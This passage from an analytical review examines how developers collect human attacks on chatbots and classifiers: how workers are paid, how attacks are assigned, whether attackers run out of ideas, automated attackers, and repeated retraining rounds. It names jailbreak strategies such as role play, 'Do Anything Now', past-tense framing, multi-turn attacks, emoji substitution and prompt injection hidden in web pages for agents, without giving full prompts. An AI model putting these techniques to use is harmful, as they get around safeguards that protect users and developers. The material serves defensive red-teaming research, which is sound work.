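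Jiang, Kummerfeld and Lasecki also ran a controlled test of bonuses. They paid Mechanical Turk workers five cents for each reworded sentence. One group could earn another five cents for a sentence nobody else had written, another for a sentence that matched someone else's, and a third got no bonus. On a 100-point measure of how far the wording departed from the original, the groups scored 69, 68 and 66, which are too close to count as different. The examples in the instructions mattered much more. The score fell from 68 to 55 when the examples changed only individual words instead of both words and sentence structure.

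The novelty bonus could not help much, because 99% of the sentences in all three groups were already distinct. Rewording a question about university courses is also much easier than breaking a chatbot. Still, a developer who wants more varied attacks might do better to change the examples than to add a bonus. Having workers reword each other's sentences instead of the original also helped. It raised the score to 74, but more of the sentences lost the original meaning. Jailbreakers do something similar when they modify each other's prompts.

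Researchers paid bonuses for fooling classifiers before they did so for chatbots. In *Beat the Machine* (2011), Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost paid workers one cent for every five web addresses they submitted, and up to 50 cents for each page that a hate speech classifier got wrong. The researchers most wanted hate speech that the classifier had missed, but workers submitted harmless pages that it had wrongly flagged, because these were easier to find. Some cheated by submitting random pages and insisting that the classifier was wrong.

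The researchers then split the two kinds of error into separate tasks and increased the bonus in proportion to the classifier's confidence in its wrong answer. After these changes, 27% of submissions to the hate speech task were real errors, compared with 9% of pages in a sample chosen to include many uncertain cases. The classifier was completely confident about a quarter of the errors that workers found. No group did the same search without a bonus, so people's ability to search could explain much of the improvement. But the first version clearly shows that a flat bonus for success leads workers to the easiest failures.

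A scheme like this also requires someone to verify each success. This is fairly simple for a web page but harder for a chatbot's reply. Reviewers in the Anthropic study often disagreed about whether an attack had worked.

Bonuses can be worth the extra cost. *Many Episode Learning in a Modular Embodied Agent via End-to-End Interaction* (2022) describes an experiment in which workers gave commands to an AI agent to expose its mistakes. The researchers reduced the base pay and added a bonus based on a score that workers could see change after each command. Nearly all the workers reached the top band of scores, up from about two-thirds in the previous experiment. Each session cost more, but workers found more language errors per dollar.

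This result combines two changes, since workers were paid for performance and also earned more. *Incentivizing High Quality Crowdwork* (2015) separates them in an experiment. Workers looked for differences between pairs of images under one of four payment arrangements: $0.50; $1.50; $0.50 followed by an unexpected $1; or $0.50 with a promised $1 for getting at least 80% right. The last three can all pay $1.50, so any difference between them must come from the terms of payment, not the amount. Repeating the experiment with everyone attacking the same chatbot would show whether rewarding success changes people's strategies or only makes them work harder.

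What the bonus rewards also matters. *Incentive-Tuning* (2026), a guide to paying people in studies of how humans make decisions with AI, warns that a large bonus alone may not improve the work. In red teaming, a developer who wants new strategies would have to reward novelty, which means comparing each attack with earlier ones before paying the bonus.

#### Hourly pay

Hourly pay removes the incentive to rush. STAR paid by the hour for this reason, and its red teamers spent an average of nearly 12 minutes on each conversation, about twice as long as Anthropic's rates allowed for. However, STAR's instructions also asked for longer conversations, so the extra time can't be attributed to pay alone.

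Seventeen of the workers in the Anthropic study came from Upwork, a freelancing site, and earned $20 an hour for the same task as the others. Ganguli and colleagues checked that the choice of platform didn't affect their conclusions about the chatbots, but they didn't report whether the hourly workers used more varied strategies or fewer templates. Such a comparison would be suggestive at best, because there were only 17 hourly workers and they may have differed from the others in many ways.

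Workers paid by the hour can be rushed too. Communications Workers of America's *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* reports on a survey of 160 people in the United States who do data work for AI companies, at a median wage of $15 an hour. More than half of those who had an estimated time for each task felt it was often too short to do the task accurately. The survey covers data work in general, and red teamers may have more freedom.

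#### Prizes

Prize contests draw people who attack AI for fun or want to prove themselves, and most of them win little or nothing. The AI security company Gray Swan runs a series of these contests. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes one held in March and April 2025, which offered $171,800 in prizes for the total number of successful attacks, for quantity and speed, and for being the first to break a model. Prizes for quantity and speed encourage similar behaviour to pay per task. A prize for being first is closer to a real attacker's incentives, because a second success of the same kind earns nothing.

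In a later contest, described in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections* (2026), 464 people held 271,588 conversations and produced 8,648 successful attacks, or one for every 31 conversations. These totals exclude duplicates only when the texts are identical, so a contestant who reused a template with one word changed would still get credit for a new attack. Repetition can make a collection less useful for both measurement and training. Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more attacks left AI agents easier to hijack, and warns that a big collection may contain the same attack many times.

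Gray Swan opened its largest contest yet on 20 October 2026, with $300,000 in prizes from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI. Contestants hide instructions in web pages or other material that an AI agent will come across during a task (Kahn, 2026, *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*). The attacker is therefore a third party, and the victim is the agent's user. The contest is useful for studying people who want to hijack other people's agents, but much less useful for studying users who want a chatbot to break its rules for them.

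Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the contest as the most realistic so far, partly because it uses the same kind of agent software that companies deploy. Reflection AI is a sponsor, and its description fits the targets better than the attackers. The organisers expel anyone who ignores an agent that starts doing things it shouldn't, a constraint that criminals don't face.

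Contestants are at least persistent. Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that the best-protected models in its first contest, in September 2024, took many hours to break, though clever contestants usually managed it within about a day. Someone paid $1.90 would be unlikely to keep trying for that long. The most successful contestant was a lawyer from Melbourne, and the contests' online community grew to about 15,000 people. Attacking agents requires more technical skill than attacking chatbots, and Fredrikson said that fewer people are now able and willing to do it.

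These contests don't isolate the effect of prize money, because they also attract different people. The Melbourne lawyer might have been just as persistent without the chance of a prize, as many hobbyists are.

### Assigning the attacks

A developer can also shape attacks by telling each person what to attack. STAR's instructions, generated by a program, covered up to five parameters per conversation. The program specified a rule for the chatbot to break, how aggressive to be (low, medium or high) and a use to imitate, such as looking for information. Red teamers chose the topic themselves. If the rule concerned hate speech or stereotypes, the program also specified a group to target, by race, gender or both.

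This spread the attacks fairly evenly across the groups, except those for which the researchers couldn't recruit enough people, including Asian men and Hispanic men. The even spread let the researchers compare the chatbot's behaviour towards each group, and they found that it was more likely to reproduce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men. They found no significant difference by race or gender alone. If people had chosen their own targets, some groups might have received too few attacks for anyone to notice the difference between women of colour and white men.

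The researchers also compared the topics of up to 4,000 conversations from each of four sources: their own data, the Anthropic attacks, a public contest at DEF CON in 2023, and conversations in which ordinary users had flagged a chatbot's behaviour as undesirable. They sorted the conversations into 20 clusters by similarity, and the table shows seven of these. The last row is calculated from the researchers' counts by adding up the smaller of the two sources' shares for each of the 20 clusters, so two sources with identical topics would score 100%.

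| Topic | Anthropic | DEF CON | STAR | Flagged by users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender and race bias, women | 4% | 1% | 25% | 2% |
| Racism | 2% | 2% | 16% | 2% |
| Medicine and wellness | 4% | 4% | 14% | 4% |
| Help with malicious acts | 21% | 1% | 1% | 0.4% |
| Creative writing, sexually explicit material | 16% | 2% | 2% | 5% |
| Advice and recommendations | 1% | 0.4% | 1% | 30% |
| Software and image analysis | 0.03% | 0.3% | 0% | 13% |
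| **Overlap with flagged conversations, all topics** | **30%** | **45%** | **31%** | |

STAR's instructions worked, in that its most common topics were the ones the researchers had assigned. But the instructions didn't spread the attacks more widely. The three largest clusters contain 56% of the STAR conversations and 52% of the Anthropic ones. STAR also overlaps with the flagged conversations no more than the Anthropic data does.

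However, the flagged conversations are a poor substitute for real attacks, because many probably came from people who were annoyed by a mistake or a refusal and weren't trying to break any rule. The four sources also involved different chatbots, and the clusters depend partly on the chatbots' replies. The low overlap therefore isn't evidence that STAR misses what adversarial users do.

The fifth row also complicates the earlier comparison with WildChat. Anthropic's reviewers rarely tagged attacks as sexual, but this analysis found that adult fiction was one of the most common themes in the same dataset. Workers may have requested more erotica than the tags indicate, but the amount is unclear because the cluster mixes sexual material with other creative writing.

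One objection to assigned attacks is that they can cover only what the designer thought of. STAR's rules came from the developer's own content policy, so nobody was told to look for harms that the policy left out. Feffer and colleagues write more generally that coverage is "largely a design decision, not a discovery". If a developer assigns 20 topics and finds attacks on all 20, this shows that the workers followed instructions, but not whether the list missed other topics.

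Open instructions don't avoid the problem. Anthropic's workers clustered around a few subjects without anyone asking them to. STAR concludes that open instructions don't give broader coverage than detailed ones, and its data support this for topics. But STAR has no conversations in the software cluster, so its designers left much the same gap as Anthropic's workers, who never tried to exploit the chatbots' ability to program.

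STAR also assigned topics and tone but left the strategy to the red teamer. At the highest level of aggression, the instructions suggested begging, threats, persuasion and tricks, and allowed any other method. These instructions don't ensure that anyone will try a cipher or a fictional world. A developer could add strategies from real jailbreaks as a sixth parameter. However, the researchers warn that people can keep only so many requirements in mind, and that detailed instructions may make it harder for experts to use their knowledge.

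Ganguli and colleagues suggest combining a list of known attacks with free exploration. If a developer left a fifth of the attempts unassigned, it could count how many used a strategy that wasn't on the list. A high count would show that the list was incomplete, but a low count would be less informative, because the workers might also miss what the designers had missed.

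## Whether human attackers reach a limit of invention

A set of paid attacks may lack a strategy because each worker ran out of ideas, because crowdworkers as a group did, or because hardly anyone would think of it. If individual workers run out of ideas, the developer can recruit more of them. If crowdworkers as a group do, the developer needs other kinds of attackers. If human invention in general has a limit, the developer could eventually collect nearly all the attacks people will try and train its chatbot on them.

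### Individual attackers

Ganguli and colleagues estimated how skilled each of Anthropic's crowdworkers was. They scored every attack by the chatbot's most harmful reply, then used a statistical model to separate the worker's effect on that score from the effects of the chatbot version, the harmfulness of the worker's plan and the labour platform. Some workers were particularly effective.

These estimates measure workers' skill at getting harmful replies, not at inventing ways to get them. A worker who repeated one reliable question hundreds of times would rank above someone who tried thirty different strategies with mixed results.

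Ganguli and colleagues did not report how the variety of a worker's attacks changed as that worker wrote more. If the public records preserve the order of the attacks, a researcher could count how many strategies in each batch of 50 were new for that worker. A falling count could mean either that prolific workers ran out of ideas or that they stopped looking for new ones because repeating old ones paid just as well.

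Other studies give only indirect evidence. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), 20 people each attacked a model for about 45 minutes. They made 82 attacks, about four per person, and 52 succeeded. On a standard workload questionnaire, participants rated effort higher than mental demand, time pressure or frustration. So people may tire long before they run out of ideas, at least when the subject is as unpleasant as stereotypes about themselves.

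Having many ideas may also matter less than working on one. In *PersonaTeaming* (2026), participants described imaginary users, called personas, and a tool rewrote attacks to suit them. One participant wrote four personas, made nine further edits and succeeded four times. Another wrote the most personas but made only three further edits and never succeeded. The study was small, so this difference could easily be due to chance.

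*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest comparison between individuals and a group. It examined 29 scenarios from a contest in which over 500 participants tried to hijack an AI agent. At least one person succeeded in every scenario. Only three people attempted all 29. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than an automated search, which succeeded in 69%.

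Even the best of the three therefore missed a quarter of what the group achieved. This doesn't prove that the group had more ideas, because a larger group is more likely to succeed even when everyone tries the same thing. If 300 people each have a 2% chance of success, there is a 99.8% chance that at least one succeeds. Contestants also put more effort into some scenarios than others. But the result is still a good reason for a developer who wants to find failures to employ many attackers rather than rely on a few talented ones.

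### Crowdworkers, specialists and students

Recruiting more people may not help if they all lack the same skills or knowledge. Comparing ordinary crowdworkers with professional attackers is one way to check. Li, Han and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, used experienced attackers at Scale AI, a company that sells red teaming. Nearly all had tested at least three leading language models before release, and all had a university degree.

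The researchers gave the specialists 240 harmful requests from HarmBench and four models with defences against jailbreaks. Up to three people worked independently on each request, with 30 minutes each. They succeeded on 52% to 88% of the requests, depending on the defence. On the three defences where the researchers also ran six automated methods, people's success rate was 20 to 65 percentage points higher than those methods' combined rate. However, the automated methods could send only one message, while 92% of the specialists' successes took more than one.

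The 48 students in *Guarding the Guardrails* had far less experience. They succeeded in 185 of their 1,364 conversations. The table compares them with the specialists and with Anthropic's crowdworkers. The success rates can't be ranked, because the models, tasks and standards of success all differed.

| | Crowdworkers, 2022 | Specialists, 2024 | Students, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time per attack | About 6 minutes or less | Up to 30 minutes | About 4 minutes |
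| Attacker's messages per conversation | Mostly 1 to 4 | 5.4 on average, successes only | 2.95 on average |
| Known strategies to draw on | Probably few | Seven tactics from earlier commercial projects | Many public jailbreaks |
| Success | 35% of attacks, by the workers' own rating | 52% to 88% of requests | 14% of conversations |

Despite having so little time per conversation, the students used all seven of the paper's families of jailbreak techniques. When they used any of these families, they combined nearly two per conversation on average. They simply asked for what they wanted in only 8% of conversations, and this worked 6% of the time, compared with 9% to 17% for the seven families.

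Some of this variety came from existing attacks. Students used the well-known "Do Anything Now" jailbreak in 22 conversations and succeeded in seven. Another 51 conversations relied mainly on phrases that computer programs had found in earlier research. Those conversations succeeded 24% of the time, more often than any of the seven families.

#### What holds crowdworkers back

Pay per attack may well be the problem, because the specialists' successful attacks took 13 to 17 minutes on average, far longer than Anthropic's rates made worthwhile. Payment itself doesn't seem to be the problem, since the specialists were paid too.

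Attackers' success may depend on their knowledge as well as their time. Li and colleagues also asked the specialists to recover dangerous biological information from a model whose developers had tried to remove it. The specialists had no technical background in biosecurity and found 30 minutes too short, so the researchers lifted the limit and let them choose their questions. The specialists spent 240 hours in total but had a lower success rate than on any of the HarmBench tests. The researchers suspect that such attacks require expertise in the subject, although removing information from a model may also be a stronger defence than training it to refuse.

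The students' results suggest that shared knowledge can partly make up for a lack of time. Crowdworkers neglected role play in 2022, but this is weak evidence about what they can do now, because they could look up dozens of public jailbreaks. To separate the effects of time and knowledge, a developer could have crowdworkers attack the same chatbot with more time, a list of known strategies, both or neither.

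An exercise's instructions can also make attackers seem less inventive than they are. Feffer and colleagues found that red-teaming exercises last anywhere from thirty minutes to two weeks. They also cite psychological research in which asking people to be creative helped them produce ideas, but the effect depended on the task's other constraints. Anthropic asked its workers to be creative but suggested four turns and one topic per conversation.

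Neither Li and colleagues nor the student challenge measured invention. The specialists assigned each successful attack to one of seven tactics, so they could never record more than seven, however inventive their attacks were. The students' labels came mainly from existing research and were refined somewhat to fit the new conversations. Labellers could easily have classed a new strategy as the most similar old one. To learn whether a group had run out of ideas, researchers would need to compare each attack with everything known before the exercise and plot how often something new appeared.

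Specialists are also expensive. *Render Before Reading* (2026) describes an exercise in which seven experts worked a total of 144 hours for about $20,000. Anthropic's crowdworkers cost at least $60,000 for nearly 39,000 attacks, so $20,000 would have bought at most about 13,000. The crowdworkers' attacks would be the better purchase only if they didn't repeat each other too much.

### The evidence for a ceiling on all human attacks

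Creo and colleagues argue that jailbreaks by people in general have reached a limit. About 90% of the 2,224,629 conversations they collected came from LMSYS-Chat-1M and WildChat, and the rest came from four smaller datasets.

They sorted the conversations by automatic toxicity scores from 0 to 1. They counted a conversation as a jailbreak attempt if the user's text scored above 0.5, and as a successful jailbreak if the chatbot's text did too. This gave 36,288 successful jailbreaks, 73,941 unsuccessful attempts and about 2.1 million normal conversations. They then took up to 10,000 conversations of each type from each dataset, 103,981 in total.

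Next, they compared the complexity of users' messages between successful jailbreaks, unsuccessful jailbreaks and normal conversations. They used twelve measures, including ease of reading and how far a program could compress the text, and a statistic called Cliff's delta:

*δ = P(X > Y) − P(X < Y)*

Here *X* is a value drawn at random from the first group and *Y* is one drawn from the second. δ is 0 if a message from either group is equally likely to be the longer one, and 1 if every message in the first group is longer than every message in the second. Creo and colleagues treated values between −0.15 and 0.15 as negligible.

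The average across all 36 comparisons was 0.016, and 33 were negligible. The other three all compared successful jailbreaks with normal conversations. Messages in successful jailbreaks tended to be slightly longer (0.20), use less varied vocabulary (−0.18) and score lower on the compression measure (−0.16).

WildChat was the only dataset suitable for studying change over a long period. The complexity and toxicity of users' messages barely changed from month to month (average δ of −0.025 and −0.04, respectively). The chatbots' replies became less toxic in June 2023 (−0.217) and mostly stayed that way, which the researchers attribute to updates to OpenAI's models.

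Creo and colleagues conclude that users are "stuck" close to the complexity of ordinary conversation, perhaps because of limits on human thought or language. If so, developers could prepare for a limited range of human attacks instead of endless escalation. The researchers acknowledge that their data cover only what people tried during the study period, and that experts might devise more sophisticated jailbreaks for others to copy.

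#### Problems with the inference

The labels are the biggest weakness. Someone who insults a chatbot or asks for explicit erotica counts as a jailbreaker, while someone who politely tricks it into writing malware counts as a normal user. If many of the conversations labelled jailbreaks are ordinary ones with rude or sexual wording, the two groups will look alike even if real jailbreaks differ from ordinary conversations.

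To illustrate how strong this effect can be, suppose a real jailbreak has a 90% chance of being longer than an ordinary message, which gives a δ of 0.8. If only a fifth of the messages labelled as jailbreaks are real ones and the rest are ordinary, the measured δ will be 0.2 × 0.8, or 0.16. The researchers found a δ of 0.20 for length, which is compatible with real jailbreaks being much longer than other messages, as they were in the set that Shen and colleagues collected from online communities.

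Measuring each message separately dilutes the difference further, because a user may paste in a long jailbreak and follow it with several short requests, and each message counts equally. The average of 0.016 is also less informative than it looks, since positive and negative differences cancel out. Finding that 33 of the 36 differences were negligible is better evidence, but it has the same problem with labels.

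Even with perfect labels, complexity would be an imperfect measure of invention. A new strategy can be written in plain words. *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* (2025) mentions past-tense framing among the effective strategies that people discovered, and changing the tense of a request hardly affects its length or vocabulary. The twelve measures would probably miss such an invention. A pasted jailbreak can also score as highly complex although the user invented nothing.

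Stable averages over time don't show that users had reached the limit of their ability either. Most people who wanted erotica or a joke had no reason to write more elaborate prompts if simple or copied ones kept working. To show a limit, the researchers would need to follow people who kept failing and see whether they came up with anything new. An average can also stay level while a small group of skilled users becomes more inventive.

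Creo and colleagues also tested whether complexity follows a power law, a distribution in which extreme values are unusually common. None of their measures did in any group, and they took this as a sign that complexity is bounded. But the alternatives they tested, exponential and lognormal distributions, have no upper limit either, though extreme values are rarer in them than under a power law.

The study supports the narrower conclusion that a filter couldn't reliably identify toxic conversations on these sites by the complexity of the user's messages. It gives little reason to think that people have run out of strategies.

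Experts continued to find jailbreaks after these conversations. In December 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that it had found universal jailbreaks, which work across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it had tested. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also describes a 40-fold increase in the expert time needed to find jailbreaks for biological misuse between two models released six months apart. This suggests that better defences made human attacks much slower but didn't stop them. It isn't direct evidence of continued invention, because a successful jailbreak needn't use a new strategy.

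### Attackers who use automation

Even if people run out of ideas, real attackers can use programs to try more variations than they could write by hand. Mulla, Dawson and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Automation Advantage in AI Red Teaming*, using data from Crucible, a free website where people practise attacking AI systems. The data cover 214,271 attempts by 1,674 users on 30 challenges between February 2024 and March 2025.

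Users who automated at least part of their attack on a challenge eventually solved it 69.5% of the time, compared with 47.6% for those who worked only by hand. The success rate per attempt was much lower, at about 2% overall. Automation was rare. The paper describes 5.2% both as the share of users who automated and as the share of attacks, but the figure best matches a count of each user once for every challenge they tried, in which 347 of about 6,600 cases involved automation.

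Users chose their own methods, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure what automation adds. Mulla and colleagues point out that nobody writes a program for a challenge they can solve by hand in a few minutes, so people tend to use automation on harder challenges. This seems to have had little effect on the overall gap. Weighting the success rates for manual attacks to match the challenges on which people used automation gives about 48%, almost the same as before.

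Skill and persistence are more likely explanations. People who can write an attack program probably know more about AI security than those who can't. The researchers also identified automation partly by the number of requests, so they nearly always counted people who gave up early as manual attackers. Automated sessions averaged 472.5 attempts, compared with eight for manual ones.

Automation is also useful largely because it can keep trying. In one session that the researchers classified as automated, the first success came on the 614th attempt. A crowdworker paid for each conversation would have abandoned that approach long before. But manual solutions took a median of 1.5 minutes, compared with 11.6 for automated ones, so people sometimes quickly find what a program reaches by exhaustive search.

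#### Attackers who use language models

The programs on Crucible often tested variations of a person's idea. Language models can also suggest the ideas, but early ones tended to repeat themselves. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022), one model was trained to attack another, and 78% of its attacks contained the word "invisible". The paper compared several automated methods with Facebook's Bot-Adversarial Dialogue data and found that none had both the most varied and the most difficult attacks. It concluded that people and programs tend to find different failures.

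Later training could narrow an attacker just as severely. *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (2025) sorted automated attacks by the 35 seed strategies from WildTeaming. When the researchers trained only the attacker, 86.3% of its attacks used a single strategy. When they trained it together with the defender, no strategy accounted for more than 30%. An attacker can succeed against an unchanging target by repeating what works, so this narrowness came from the training set-up rather than a fixed limit of language models.

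*Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* reports that by 2025, the best AI attackers performed about as well as experienced human red teamers. It adds that automated methods still did not find on their own some strategies that people had found, such as spreading an attack over several messages. Once someone has described such a strategy, though, anyone can include it in a program.

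In *RedDarwin* (2026), AI agents could choose from a collection of attack methods, adjust them, write extra code and change course after each reply. They could send the target at most ten messages for each harmful goal, and they found an average of 2.6 different methods that worked. Against one leading model, they achieved every goal within four messages. Different methods may share the same strategy, so 2.6 isn't a count of new strategies.

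A person who uses a system like this needs little skill and few ideas, and can easily test several methods on every request and keep whichever works. Attacks that paid crowdworkers write by hand could include every strategy people think of and still underrepresent such a user.

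## How strategies change over repeated rounds of collection

When a developer retrains a chatbot on workers' attacks and then has the workers attack it again, methods that worked before may fail, so workers have to find others or give up. Repeated rounds might therefore produce strategies that a single round misses, but they might also lead workers to odd attacks that few real users would make. Most of the evidence comes from experiments on classifiers, programs that sort text into categories, so it applies to chatbots only indirectly.

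### Three rounds against a filter

Dinan, Humeau and colleagues (2019), in *Build it Break it Fix it for Dialogue Safety*, collected attacks on a filter for offensive messages over repeated rounds. They trained the first version on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages. Crowdworkers then wrote messages that they considered offensive but the filter marked as safe. After every 1,000 such messages, the researchers retrained the filter and began a new round. From the second round on, a message had to get past both the original filter and the latest one. In each session, a worker could earn up to five points, with two attempts at each, but the points had no cash value.

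For comparison, other workers wrote 3,000 offensive messages without having to get past a filter. The last column of the table covers a later round in which workers continued a conversation.

| | No filter | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Conversation round |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 5 | | 4.56 | 2.56 | 1.6 | 2.89 |
| Messages with profanity | 18.2% | 2.6% | 1.5% | 1.2% | 1.6% |
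| Messages with the word "not" | 2.8% | 5.8% | 5.5% | 9.8% | 4.9% |
| Average length in characters | 48.6 | 53.7 | 44.5 | 45.7 | 36.6 |

Most of the fall in profanity came before any retraining, when workers first had to get past a filter. Retraining reduced it only from 26 messages in 1,000 to 12. Negation, which lets a writer insult someone without using an insulting word, doubled in the first round, stayed level in the second and rose sharply in the third. A single round with instant feedback was enough to move workers away from ordinary insults. Between 100 messages from workers who had no filter and 100 from the first round, figurative language rose from 11% to 19% and bullying fell from 60% to 28%.

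The falling scores reflect a steep drop in the share of messages that got past the filters, from about 74% in the first round to 31% in the second and 18% in the third. This drop does not necessarily mean that workers were running out of attacks.

### A new format reopens attacks

After the third round, the researchers showed workers part of a conversation between two strangers and asked them to continue it offensively. The average score rose to 2.89, although workers faced the same filter produced by the three earlier rounds. In one example, a person says they love to read, and the other replies that reading the menu doesn't count. The filter judged each message separately, and nothing in that reply is offensive by itself.

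The earlier decline therefore showed that workers were running short of single messages whose wording hides the offence, but not of other ways to be offensive. They had not exhausted even single messages, since nearly one in five still succeeded in the third round.

Workers did better in the conversation round than in the third round by either reported figure, but it's unclear how much easier the round was because the two figures don't match. Dinan and colleagues report a score of 2.89, but they also report that 76.8% of the round's messages got past the filters. With two attempts per point, that rate would give a score of about 4.7. The same calculation reproduces the first three scores to within about 0.1, so the mismatch is probably an error or an undescribed difference in how the researchers counted.

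Something similar happened with hate speech. In *Learning from the Worst*, Vidgen, Thrush and colleagues (2020) had 20 trained annotators attack a hate speech filter over four rounds of about 10,000 entries each. The fooling rate, the share of attempts in a round that succeed, fell from 54.7% to 34.3%, then to 27.8% and 27.7%, so progress seemed to have levelled off. In *Hatemoji*, Kirk, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) asked annotators to attack a filter trained on all four rounds using emoji, for example by replacing a threatening verb with a picture of a weapon. The filter was good at detecting hateful text, but its training data contained few emoji, and the researchers ran three more rounds to improve it.

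A developer whose workers are succeeding less often at attacking a chatbot could let them use longer conversations, other languages or uploaded images. If their success rate jumps, the earlier decline applied only to the old format.

### The cost on real users' text

Dinan and colleagues also tested their filters on Wikipedia comments that they had kept out of training. They used a score called F1, which combines precision *P*, the share of flagged messages that really are offensive, with recall *R*, the share of offensive messages that the filter flags:

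*F1 = 2PR / (P + R)*

| Training data | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia comments only | 85.3 | 81.5 | 83.3 |
| Plus three rounds of attacks | 71.4 | 86.1 | 78.0 |
| Plus the same amount of ordinary worker data | 82.2 | 82.0 | 82.1 |

For every 100 offensive comments, the original filter caught about 82 and raised 14 false alarms. After three rounds of attacks, it caught 86 but raised 35 false alarms. The attacks contained little obvious abuse, so training on them probably made the filter more likely to flag harmless wording. The same amount of ordinary crowdworker data lowered the score by only about one point, so crowdworkers' writing in general wasn't the problem.

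In return, the filter became much better at catching attacks, scoring 67.6 on held-out attacks from the three rounds, compared with 41.8 for the filter trained on ordinary worker data. The Wikipedia comments represent ordinary abuse by real people rather than real attacks, because the editors were not trying to get past a filter or provoke a bot. A chatbot's equivalent of a false alarm is refusing a harmless request.

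The size of this loss varies. Goldzycher, Röttger and Schneider (2024) ran four rounds of data collection against a German hate speech filter in *Improving Adversarial Data Collection by Supporting Annotators*. The filter's score rose by 18 to 20 points on adversarial data and on a separate set of diagnostic tests, and dropped only slightly on existing datasets of web text. Kirk and colleagues accepted a retrained filter only if it still did well on the earlier text-only rounds. A rule like this can limit the damage, but the check would have to include real users' text to prevent the loss that Dinan and colleagues found.

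#### A randomised test of one round

In *On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (2021), Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues tested the effect of a single round in a randomised experiment. They asked 741 crowdworkers to write questions about short Wikipedia passages. One group tried to fool a BERT question-answering model, another tried to fool an ELECTRA model, and the third had no model to fool. Everyone earned $0.75 for five questions. Workers in the first two groups also earned $0.15 for each question that fooled the model, so they could double their pay.

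Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better than models trained on ordinary questions on adversarial tests from earlier research, but worse on most of 12 other datasets. BERT, for instance, scored significantly higher on nine of the 12 when trained on ordinary questions.

The experiment also shows how the target changed what workers wrote. In a sample of 1,130 ordinary questions, 148 began with "when". In a sample of the same size from workers trying to fool BERT, 103 did. Among questions that had fooled it, the figure was 50. The researchers suggest that workers saw BERT answering questions about dates correctly and switched to other kinds of questions. Because the researchers assigned workers to groups at random, the difference must come from the model and the bonus, not from who took part.

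Training on a random sample of the adversarial workers' questions usually gave better results than training only on those that fooled the model. The questions that didn't fool it probably kept the data closer to normal questions. A developer who discards unsuccessful attacks on a chatbot may lose this benefit.

### Twenty rounds

One round may be too few. In *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021) ran 20 rounds of data collection on a language-inference task, in which a model decides whether a statement follows from a paragraph. They used only ten paragraphs so that the model could improve quickly.

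Crowdworkers wrote 550 statements per round under each of three conditions: no model to fool, a fixed model, or a model the researchers retrained after every round. Workers with a model earned a bonus for each statement that fooled it, if other workers agreed on the right answer. A round took about a day.

Workers fooled the fixed model at a roughly constant rate, but fooled the retrained model less often as the rounds went on. The fixed model served as a control, which Dinan and colleagues lacked. If workers had become tired or run out of ideas, they should have fooled the fixed model less often too, so retraining is the most likely reason for the decline.

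The researchers compared equal numbers of statements from each condition.

| | No model | Fixed model | Updated model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different words | 4,000 | 4,200 | 4,300 |
| Different word pairs | 23,300 | 24,800 | 25,600 |
| Similarity to the closest other statement (lower is more varied) | 41.2 | 41.9 | 39.5 |
| Average length in words | 10.1 | 10.9 | 12.1 |
| Reading level | 4.9 | 5.4 | 5.9 |
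| Complexity of sentence structure | 2.0 | 2.1 | 2.3 |

The larger vocabulary is weak evidence of variety, because statements written against the updated model were a fifth longer than those written with no model, and longer texts contain more different words anyway. The similarity scores are more convincing. Statements written against the updated model were the least alike, while those written against the fixed model were slightly more alike than those written with no model. Sentence structure also grew steadily more complex over the rounds, but only when the researchers updated the model.

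The researchers compared the kinds of training data by testing models on about 1,000 statements that they and other experts had written without a model to fool. Ordinary data gave the best results for the first four rounds. By the twentieth round, training on statements written against the updated model gave better results, with 84.4% accuracy. It led to 26% fewer errors than training on ordinary data, which implies that ordinary data gave an accuracy of about 79%. People scored 93.2%.

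The researchers stopped after 20 rounds because the model's accuracy on statements held out from the collection had begun to level off, a form of saturation in which more collection brings little further benefit. Workers hadn't necessarily run out of difficult statements, since the model was still almost nine points less accurate than people. *Dynabench* (2021), which describes a platform that several of these teams used, cites an earlier project that had hoped a moving target would avoid saturation.

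The large improvement on the ten paragraphs over twenty rounds also didn't extend to new material. On two outside test sets, models from all three conditions did about as well as the model the researchers had started with.

### What carries over to chatbots

Updating the target between rounds probably helps with chatbots too, because a worwho has found an attack that works has little reason to change it until it stops working. Adversarial data for chatbots may also take several rounds to become worthwhile. The statements in the 20-round study cost about twice as much as ordinary ones, so a developer who stopped after two or three rounds could pay more for worse training data. The exact number of rounds is unlikely to be the same for chatbots, because the study's ten paragraphs offer far less variety than everything people might ask a chatbot.

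The lack of improvement on outside tests is more worrying for a developer, because real users' attacks also come from outside the collection process. A chatbot could improve in every round against the same workers without becoming much safer against anyone else.

None of these experiments measured jailbreak strategies, such as role play or disguised wording. A set of statements can have more varied words and longer sentences but still rely on the same few tricks. The tasks also limited each worker to a sentence or two, so nobody could build up an attack gradually.

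#### When success is a matter of opinion

A statement entered the 20-round dataset only if at least four in five workers agreed on the right answer. It is often much less clear whether a chatbot's reply is harmful. *A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (Shirali, Abebe and Hardt, 2022) shows mathematically why this ambiguity could become a bigger problem as the rounds go on. If people label some cases arbitrarily, no classifier can learn to get them right, and attackers will keep finding "mistakes" among them. When such cases are more common than the classifier's normal errors, they can eventually make up a substantial share of the collected data.

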